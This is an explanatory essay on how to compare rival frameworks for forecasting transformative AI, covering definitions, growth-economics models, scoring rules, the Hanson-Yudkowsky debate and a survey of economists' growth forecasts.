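# How to judge between rival frameworks for forecasting transformative AI

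## What is being forecast, and what a framework is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Researchers, companies and governments now try to forecast when such AI will arrive and how fast the world will change once it does.

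Two forecasts from 2026 give dates decades apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written in November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave 2050 as the most likely midpoint for a similar-sounding milestone.

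Such a gap can arise partly because people are forecasting different events, and partly because they put different numbers into similar calculations. The rest comes from starting with different kinds of model, and is the hardest part to settle.

### Definitions of transformative AI

Karnofsky added a more detailed definition to the comparison with past revolutions. AI counts as transformative if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that scale. It also counts if, unaided and at roughly human cost, it can do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages. A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, qualifies if it drives such a transition itself. Karnofsky conceded that this leaves plenty of room for judgement. *The Transformative Potential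 of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also found it far from obvious what change "comparable" to the industrial revolution would amount to.

Forecasters therefore usually forecast something they can measure instead. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages uses the automation of most work. The AI Futures Project uses the automation of AI research, and looks for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

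AI could meet these definitions in different decades. A company might automate its own research while robots still cannot do most physical jobs, and output might lag behind both because power plants take years to build. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three dates: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the third, so a prediction of human-level AI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be correct. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. The lag for AI may be much shorter, because software spreads faster than electric motors did.

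*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), shows how widely the definitions can diverge. The researchers asked the economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even so, the median economist forecast American growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), gives the economists' 80% range as 1.0 to 7.0%. In that scenario, AI would come close to meeting the test of jobs and wages around 2030 but would still miss the growth test twenty years later. A forecaster who expects AI to meet the first test and one who doubts it will meet the second may therefore agree about everything AI will be able to do.

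The wording of a question can also change the forecast date. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines could match humans. The answers give a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time that deployment takes, but both questions asked only when this would be feasible. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is strange and suggests that many respondents answered without much thought.

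Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. The expert panel's milestone requires a commercial AI system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's milestone for white-collar work requires AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. The second milestone requires more skill, yet the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect it decades sooner than the panel expects the first.

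### Framework, model and parameter

Suppose a measured quantity has risen from 100 to 150 over ten years. Three curves pass through both values: a straight line, an exponential (which grows by the same percentage every year) and a hyperbola (which here reaches infinity at a finite date).

| Year | Straight line | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 125 | 122 | 120 |
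| 10 (last data) | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 20 | 200 | 225 | 300 |
| 25 | 225 | 276 | 600 |
| 30 | 250 | 338 | infinite |

During the ten years of data, the curves are never much more than 5 apart, so a measurement error of a few per cent would hide the difference. Ten years after the data end, they give 200, 225 and 300. Ten years after that, one of them has no finite value.

Each curve is a model: a worked-out rule that yields a forecast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses an equation that covers all three. If A is the quantity, its rate of change is

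dA/dt = k × A^r

where k and r are parameters, numbers that a forecaster can change while keeping the rest of the model. With r = 0 the quantity grows by a fixed amount each year, which is the straight line. With r = 1 the yearly gain is proportional to what is already there, which gives the exponential. Any r above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, and the hyperbola in the table has r = 2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity itself. The claim is that such a curve may fit well over a long climb, until some limit takes over.

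A small change in a parameter can change a forecast a great deal. Lowering r from 2 to 1.5, with k chosen so that the curve still passes through 100 and 150, moves the date of infinity from year 30 to year 54. Real forecasters differ in this way too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used the same model in August but gave median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for AI that makes human programmers dispensable. The dates by which they gave such AI a 90% chance of arriving ranged from 2030 to 2070.

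A framework is a family of models that share a choice of what to measure, what causes change and which past events count as similar. The quantity in the table is still unnamed, and a framework would specify what it is. If it is world output, r might exceed 1 because of a loop that Davidson describes: more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. If the quantity is AI capability, r might exceed 1 because better AI does better research on AI. The curve would be the same in both cases, but a fall in birth rates would be relevant to the first explanation and hardly relevant to the second.

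A single framework can also produce more than one curve. Within growth economics, Davidson compares two extrapolations. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and extending that trend gives an exponential curve. World output since 10,000 BCE fits a curve that reaches infinity by 2047.

Three frameworks account for much of the disagreement about transformative AI:

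- **Growth economics** studies how output grows from labour, capital and ideas. Its forecasts depend heavily on how fully AI can replace human workers, both in producing goods and in research.
- **Evolutionary ecology** studies how competing populations of replicators (things that make copies of themselves) change and coexist under selection. Forecasters who apply it to AI ask which kinds of system will spread, and whether they will displace their competitors or live alongside them.
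- **Intelligence-centred models** make the capability of minds, and their power to improve minds, the driver of the forecast. They go back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion", an idea that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008.

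### Why data alone rarely settle the choice

Karnofsky counts only two comparable transitions in roughly the last 10,000 years, and many different patterns fit two cases. Transformative AI itself has never happened, so every forecaster has to pick a stand-in, such as the industrial revolution or the spread of electricity, and the framework largely determines which one. The frameworks also measure different things. A year of ordinary economic growth counts against a forecast that AI would raise output at once, but it is little evidence about whether AI research is speeding up inside a few companies.

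Researchers can disagree about the trend in even a single, well-measured series. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which METR read as exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, to 15 of the leading systems in METR's data. They estimated that the steepest point had already passed, in June 2025.

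Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the way they measured error favored their curve. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counted the same for a weak system as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon itself and measured the errors on that scale, where the few newest systems count most. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that the data cannot rule out either kind of growth. They support their case for a slowdown with a causal theory, that training AI to reason step by step gave a boost that will run out.

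New data proved more useful than fitting the old data better. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a system outside those 15, was nearly five hours, which Sarma and colleagues note is above the exponential trend. That counts against an early levelling-off. It does not show whether growth economics or an intelligence-centred model is the better guide, since both are compatible with fast progress in software.

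### Probability forecasts, likelihood and scores

A probability forecast assigns a probability to an event described precisely enough for others to check whether it happened. The forecast's conditions matter as much as the number. For example, the expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The panel's conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, so by rough interpolation the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

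Likelihood is the probability that a framework, or a model within it, gave to what was later observed. For example, in August 2026 the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than 4% to AI speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. In November its forecasters inferred a factor of 1.7 from a METR report on Anthropic. The inference is uncertain, because METR thought that anything from 1.3 to 3 was plausible for the total speed-up, of which AI accounted for perhaps 80%. Even if the inference is right, the low likelihood counts against the model only in comparison with others. A rival that had given the same event 20% would have done at least five times as well, but one that had given it 1% would have done worse.

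Scoring rules turn a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It appears below with its sign reversed, as a penalty, so that lower is better under both rules. Imagine that one framework gives 90% and another 60% to the same event:

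| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log penalty, event happens | Log penalty, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

A confident forecast that an event will happen scores well if it happens and very badly if it does not. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes 60% but announces 90% should expect a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, whereas announcing 60% gives a better (lower) expected score of 0.24.

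The Brier and logarithmic scores differ sharply on events that a forecaster thought nearly impossible. If such an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% have almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2, and a careless forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score is also tied directly to likelihood. When the event in the table happens, the two penalties differ by 0.41, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 0.9 divided by 0.6.

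With these tools, a person deciding how far to trust each framework can work in this order:

1. Find out whether a disagreement is about the definition, a parameter or the framework.
2. State each framework fully enough that it predicts something.
3. Get the rival camps to name events to which they give different probabilities, before the outcome is known.
4. Test the models on past data, and check how earlier forecasts of technology and of AI turned out.
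5. Combine the frameworks that survive, giving each a weight.
6. Change the weights as new evidence arrives.

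## Finding out whether a disagreement is about the framework

Disagreements about frameworks are the hardest to settle, so it makes sense to check first whether two forecasters differ only about definitions, facts or parameters.

| Source of disagreement | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Ask both for the probability of one measurable event, worded without the disputed term | The gap closes |
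| Fact | Ask both to assume the same answer to a question about the past or present | The gap closes |
| Parameter | Put one forecaster's numbers into the other's model | The model gives roughly the first forecaster's answer |
| Framework | Ask both which past events count as evidence, and why | Their lists differ, and the gap survives the other tests |

Many disagreements have more than one source, in which case a test closes only part of the gap.

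### The tests applied to growth forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. A little of this spread arises because the estimates measure different things. One OECD study in the collection estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to output per worker. A reader who compared the first range with someone else's forecast of output per worker would see a disagreement where there may be none.

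The 30% figure comes from GATE, a model built at the research group Epoch AI, run with its default settings. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect growth of 30% over the next ten years, so the model's forecast should be treated as separate from his own.

The dispute at the low end of the collection is clearly about parameters. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that 20% of tasks in the American economy are exposed to AI, and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating a task saves 27% of its labour cost, and labour accounts for a little over half of all costs, so productivity rises by about 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.7%, over the decade, which gives the 0.07 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but read the evidence on each input differently, which raised the estimate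 nearly tenfold, to a median of 0.68 points a year.

The swap fails with a forecast by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose model gives growth of 18% a year if AI can do all work within 20 years. If AI took over every task in Acemoglu's formula and cut the labour cost of each to zero, productivity would rise by about 57% in ten years, or 4.6% a year. (Acemoglu would not use the formula this way, because it rests on a theorem about small changes.) AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) begins explaining the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek by asking which jobs AI can automate. The calculation suggests that most of the gap would remain even if they agreed on the answer. In Korinek and Suh's model, abundant machines replace scarce labour, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth, a mechanism that Acemoglu's formula lacks. Both models belong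 to growth economics, so even forecasters who share a framework can disagree in ways that changing the numbers won't resolve.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began their 2008 debate by trying to find out why they disagreed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints their blog posts and the comments each left on the other's posts.

In "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that few events in history would match its impact. Both thought it could come either from hand-written code or from emulating human brains on computers, though they differed modestly about which would come first. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly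 powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

A difference in definitions does not explain the gap, since Hanson described one event and gave both probabilities for it. Disagreement about historical facts does not explain it either. Yudkowsky wrote a post about the origin of life to check whether the two saw the past differently, and Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in it. The test for parameters cannot begin, because Yudkowsky was willing to predict that engineers who thought a million times faster would speed up technological progress, but not by how much. When Hanson once suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates, Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce numbers.

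Hanson's and Yudkowsky's reactions to one historical case point to a difference in framework. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools to help it build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson considered this close to an ideal test of whether a small group could improve its own tools until it overtook everyone else. The team did not overtake others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky accepted the history but found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting".

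Hanson traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the abstractions that each of them trusted. "Abstraction, Not Analogy" explains that an abstraction keeps some details of a thing and ignores others, and that which details matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's texture and colour matter when judging it as wall decoration, but not when estimating the effort of carrying it. For the creation of machine minds, Hanson relied on concepts from the study of innovation and economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tried out over decades on many kinds of growing system. Yudkowsky's concepts, such as "optimization", were largely his own, and few others had applied them to anything. Hanson's rule was to prefer the vetted concepts and to put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to replace them.

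Yudkowsky answered in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that an abstraction is a boundary around things grouped for prediction, and that somebody has to decide where to draw it. If "singularity" covers human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, then using the word already assumes most of Hanson's conclusion. Yudkowsky used Hanson's own example of a hammer to show where boundaries come from. Hanson had written that volume and mass determine how hard a tool is to carry in a kit, but a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and would be a great nuisance. People notice that shape matters too when they picture themselves packing the kit, so they are reasoning about causes and then redrawing the category. Grouping AI with farming would need the same kind of reasoning, so on Yudkowsky's view Hanson could not avoid it by appealing to past cases.

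Yudkowsky was right that choosing a category takes a causal judgement. Hanson made one himself when he described Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speed-up of growth through a stronger feedback channel, and concluded that the concepts of growth economics applied to it. But Yudkowsky's point does not show that his own causal judgement was reliable. He wondered how often such reasoning had beaten extrapolating trends when the two conflicted, and could not think of a historical case to check. Hanson's rule at least lets an outsider look up who has used a concept, on what, and with what success. Its weakness is that economists vetted their concepts on economies in which humans did all the research, and the dispute is about what would happen if humans no longer did.

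### The outside view, the inside view and reference class tennis

An outside view predicts from what happened in similar cases, and an inside view predicts from the details of the case at hand. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes experiments on planning. People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no such plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, as they said they had with earlier essays, so they would have predicted better from their past experience alone.

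"The Weak Inside View", one of the 2008 posts, sets out when each approach should work. If every part of a system behaves predictably, as in a moon rocket, engineers can calculate a result nobody has seen before. If there are many past cases with similar causes, and planners tend to be too optimistic, the outside view does better. Yudkowsky put self-improving AI in neither group, because the causes would change. Human engineers produced Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, so he saw no reason to extend the trend past the point where much faster minds take over the engineering. For such cases he recommended a "weak" inside view, which means drawing only rough conclusions, and only when the arguments lean heavily one way.

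Yudkowsky (2005) had taken a harder line three years earlier in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list. He argued that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from one distribution, and that no past situation was similar enough to AI to allow an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson objected that the article they were discussing set no such requirement.

The set of past cases that a forecaster uses is called a reference class. "Reference class tennis" is Yudkowsky's name for an argument in which each side keeps returning its own favourite class. His 2010 essay sets three of them side by side:

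| Who chose it | Reference class for self-improving AI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| taw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing happens, since no such belief has come true |
| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The whole economy starts to grow much faster |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the step from evolution to human design | One system improves itself and breaks with all earlier trends |

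Yudkowsky added his own class mainly to show how easy it is to propose one, since whatever happens, somebody can say afterwards that it resembled their examples. The choice of class also matters in more ordinary forecasts. Aghion and Bunel estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies, and Cunningham reports that they got 1.3 points a year from Europe's electrification in the 1920s and 0.8 from the American computer boom around 2000. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* gives the American response to Covid-19 as another example. A ranking of countries compiled from earlier data was the wrong guide because it left out political failures, but a forecaster could not have learned this beforehand from the method itself.

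In a comment on the 2010 essay, Hanson denied that he had ever tried to end the argument by citing past cases. He described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, with outside views relying on features that people widely recognise as useful and inside views on longer chains of inference about what happens within a system. For him, the question was how well grounded the concepts are at either end.

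Hanson answered more fully in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013). He denied that farming and industry were the one true analogy and called the past jumps in growth a useful but weak starting point. Over the last few million years, dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone, yet the overall rate has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times. AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, and would be unlikely to cause a fourth jump unless well-tested concepts gave some reason to think it special. Hanson thought most of those concepts should come from growth economics, at least "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth".

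This position is more modest than the one Yudkowsky attacked, and Hanson had never been certain of the pattern. In 2008 he gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before. But under his answer, forecasters must still choose, now between academic fields instead of past events. Evolutionary biologists have also tested their concepts for generations, and a forecaster who started from their field would list different cases. Hanson picked economics because it deals with growth in the broadest range of abilities, which is itself a judgement about what AI most resembles. His condition about self-growth is easier to use because it can be checked against evidence. If AI is already speeding up research inside AI companies, as some forecasters inferred in 2026, his reason for deferring to economists has started to weaken.

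Yudkowsky suggested a practical way to get past disputes over reference classes, which is to list the events behind each forecast without the label that groups them and see how much they still imply. Listed this way, Hanson's series of growth modes tracks brain size at first, then population, then economic output. Treating those as one quantity requires an argument, and the two sides should be discussing that argument. Yudkowsky's own class, listed the same way, has two events, neither of which involved a machine.

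### Measuring where a disagreement lies

Researchers can also use a survey to find out why a large group disagrees. Cunningham had concluded that people's forecasts of AI's economic impact differ mainly because they expect different progress in AI, and that they largely agree about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this between October 2025 and February 2026. Their sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the responses to correct for this.

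Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled human a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave these average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Everyone then forecast the economy twice over, once all things considered and once supposing that each scenario came true. The medians for annual growth in American GDP were:

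| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Supposing the same AI for everybody separates two questions that an ordinary forecast mixes together: how capable AI will become, and what capable AI will do to the economy. To measure disagreement about each, Karger and colleagues used variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one, and pooled the distributions. The variance of the pool then splits into four parts. For the economists, the shares were:

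| Part of the variance | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between people about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

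Most of the variance comes from the economists' own uncertainty. Of the disagreement between them, 98% (16.1 ÷ (16.1 + 0.3)) is about how AI would affect growth by 2030 and 2% is about AI progress, which is the opposite of what Cunningham concluded.

Suppose two economists both expect growth of 4% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it. One gives rapid progress a 30% chance and the other 10%, so their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 2.2%. Each is 0.2 points from the average, so disagreement about the chance of rapid progress contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but one expects growth of 5% with it and 2.5% without it, and the other expects 3% and 1.5%. Each is 1 point from the average with rapid progress and 0.5 points from it without, so disagreement about effects contributes 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.4.

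In general, disagreement about AI progress contributes

(difference in average growth between the scenarios)² × (variance of the probabilities)

which in the first example is 2² × 0.1² = 0.04. If both economists expected growth of 22% with rapid progress, the same disagreement about its probability would contribute 20² × 0.1² = 4, a hundred times as much.

The economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress was. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The published shares imply that their average growth forecast was only about 1 percentage point higher under rapid progress, so this disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts. Disagreement about AI progress accounted for a standard deviation of about 0.08 percentage points in those forecasts, and disagreement about its effects accounted for about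 0.6.

Cunningham's conclusion may therefore hold for a different set of people. His collection includes models in which full automation brings growth of 18 or 30% a year, and among forecasters who believe those models, the date of full automation matters a great deal. Few such forecasters influenced the survey's result. Karger and colleagues also capped the tails of the growth distributions at 10% to keep outliers from dominating, so the results could not fully reflect the forecasts of anyone who expected growth of 20 to 30%, the range some forecasters use to define transformative AI.

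The split between capabilities and effects has other weak points. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may picture different AI when they read the same description, which would make a disagreement about capabilities look like one about effects. They think this happened little, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction, towards faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also counts some disagreement about capabilities as disagreement about effects, since the economists disagreed widely about which of the two was likelier. But their median growth forecasts for the two were close, at 2.0 and 2.6%. By a rough calculation from the quartiles, the merger could account for about a tenth of the variance attributed to effects, which is too little to change the conclusion for 2030. The figures for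 2050 are harder to interpret, because the scenarios stop at 2030 and people may expect very different progress in the two decades after that.

The respondents' explanations suggest that their disagreement about effects involved more than a parameter such as how many years companies take to adopt new tools. In Karger and colleagues' summary of the survey, many economists reasoned from electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. Respondents in the top fifth of growth forecasts more often argued that AI would make scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh such obstacles. The two groups relied on different past cases and different causes of growth, so averaging their estimates of adoption speed would not resolve their disagreement.

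## What growth economics assumes and predicts

Economists who expect AI to add little to growth often start from the same two equations as economists who expect it to cause an explosion in growth. One equation describes how an economy turns machines, workers and ideas into output, and the other describes how research adds to the stock of ideas. The two groups disagree about what happens once machines can do the work of people.

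### The production function and the ideas equation

A common form of the production function is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labour. A is the level of technology, or stock of ideas, which determines how much output a given amount of capital and labour yields. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third. Doubling capital alone therefore raises output by only about 26%, because there are no extra workers to use the new machines. Doubling both capital and labour, for example by building and staffing a copy of every factory, doubles output.

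A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same ideas as the first. Davidson gives the example of a solar panel design, which any number of factories can follow at once. An economy that doubles its capital and labour and also improves its ideas therefore more than doubles its output.

The ideas equation is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^φ

R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If λ is 1 and φ is 3, an economy that has doubled its technology needs eight times as many researchers to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

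Technology can grow at a steady rate only if R^λ grows as fast as A^φ, which gives

growth rate of A = (λ/φ) × growth rate of R

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reports an estimate of about one third for λ/φ. At that value, technology improves by 1% a year if research effort grows by 3% a year, and improves more and more slowly if research effort stops growing. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. Davidson gave a probability of about 75% that they correctly explain the steady growth since 1900. Without AI, they imply that economic growth will slow this century, because population growth is slowing and growth in the number of researchers will eventually slow too.

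### Why labour that can be accumulated leads to explosive growth

Davidson calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Labour stopped being accumulable when birth rates began to fall around 1880, but AI that could do any job would make it accumulable again, since companies could spend their revenue on more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out what follows in standard models:

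1. While labour is fixed, extra capital adds less and less. Davidson imagines handing out laptops until nobody is left to use them.
2. If AI can do every job, the same money buys both the laptops and their users. Doubling the total doubles output, so the production function becomes Y = A × K, with AI workers counted as part of K.
3. Higher output also pays for more research. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^(λ/φ), or about 1.25 if λ/φ is 0.32.
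4. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 for each doubling of what people invest. The larger output pays for a still larger round of investment, and the growth rate climbs as the economy expands.

In general, growth accelerates whenever β + λ/φ is greater than 1, where β is the exponent on all the physical inputs that can be bought with output. Erdil and Besiroglu's reading of the evidence implies that growth accelerates for any β above 0.68. The table applies their condition to three cases.

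| What machines can do | β | β + λ/φ | Output after inputs double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 0.33 | 0.65 | × 1.6 |
| Research and production | 1.00 | 1.32 | × 2.5 |
| Both, with 5% of income going to land and other natural resources | 0.95 | 1.27 | × 2.4 |

In the first case, each round of growth leads to a smaller one, and the loop dies out. Trammell and Korinek therefore find that automating production would raise growth dramatically under most assumptions, while automating research alone might not. The effect of automating research depends on the industry. They calculate that λ/φ could be as high as 5 for semiconductors if chip designers gained nothing from discoveries made elsewhere. Intelligence-centred forecasters rely on high values like this for AI software.

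Explosive growth may not need new ideas if AI workers are cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and find that output grows by more than 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They put the cost at $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, the economy would have to save 20% of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the economy would have to save all of its output.

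The $15,000 also looks more like the yearly cost of running an AI worker than the price of building one. The chip Erdil and Besiroglu describe costs $60,000, including three years of electricity, and could run 1.6 workers, or $37,500 per worker. At that price, the required saving rate is 38% of output. But they expect hardware prices to keep halving about every two and a half years. If they are right, even a tenfold error in the cost would delay the result by only about eight years.

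The ideas equation is less certain than its wide use suggests. In rival models that Trammell and Korinek describe, a fixed number of researchers can sustain steady growth, and something other than their number limits the growth rate. Researchers may have to run experiments one after another, so that adding more researchers stops helping. Or companies may hold back on research because faster progress shortens the time in which each can profit from an invention. Automating research would then raise growth only a little or not at all. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* suggests that forecasters of AI may have settled on the semi-endogenous view partly because its main proponent, the economist Charles Jones, happens to be interested in AI.

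### Why bottlenecks can prevent it

The case for an explosion is strongest if AI can do every job. Suppose instead that it takes over tasks accounting for a share s of all costs and becomes a times as productive at them, while the rest of the economy stays as it is. If the tasks complement each other, so that more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another, output might be multiplied by

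1 ÷ (s/a + (1 − s))

| Productivity gain a | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

If productivity rises by a factor of a in a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/a). As a grows, this approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s), so unlimited productivity in half of the economy only doubles output, and unlimited productivity in nine tenths of it raises output tenfold. When s is 0.5, going from a hundredfold productivity gain to an unlimited one adds about 1% to output, whereas automating more tasks adds a great deal.

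The formula assumes one particular degree of complementarity. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 if tasks must be combined in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes a better replacement for another. The formula has σ = 0.5. For other values below 1, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the limit as

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

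Software makes up about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider AI that is infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy. Output then rises by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3, but more than triples at σ = 0.75.

In these examples, the people and machines that AI replaces do not move to other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that they do, which multiplies the limit by a further 1 ÷ (1 − s):

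| Share automated | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

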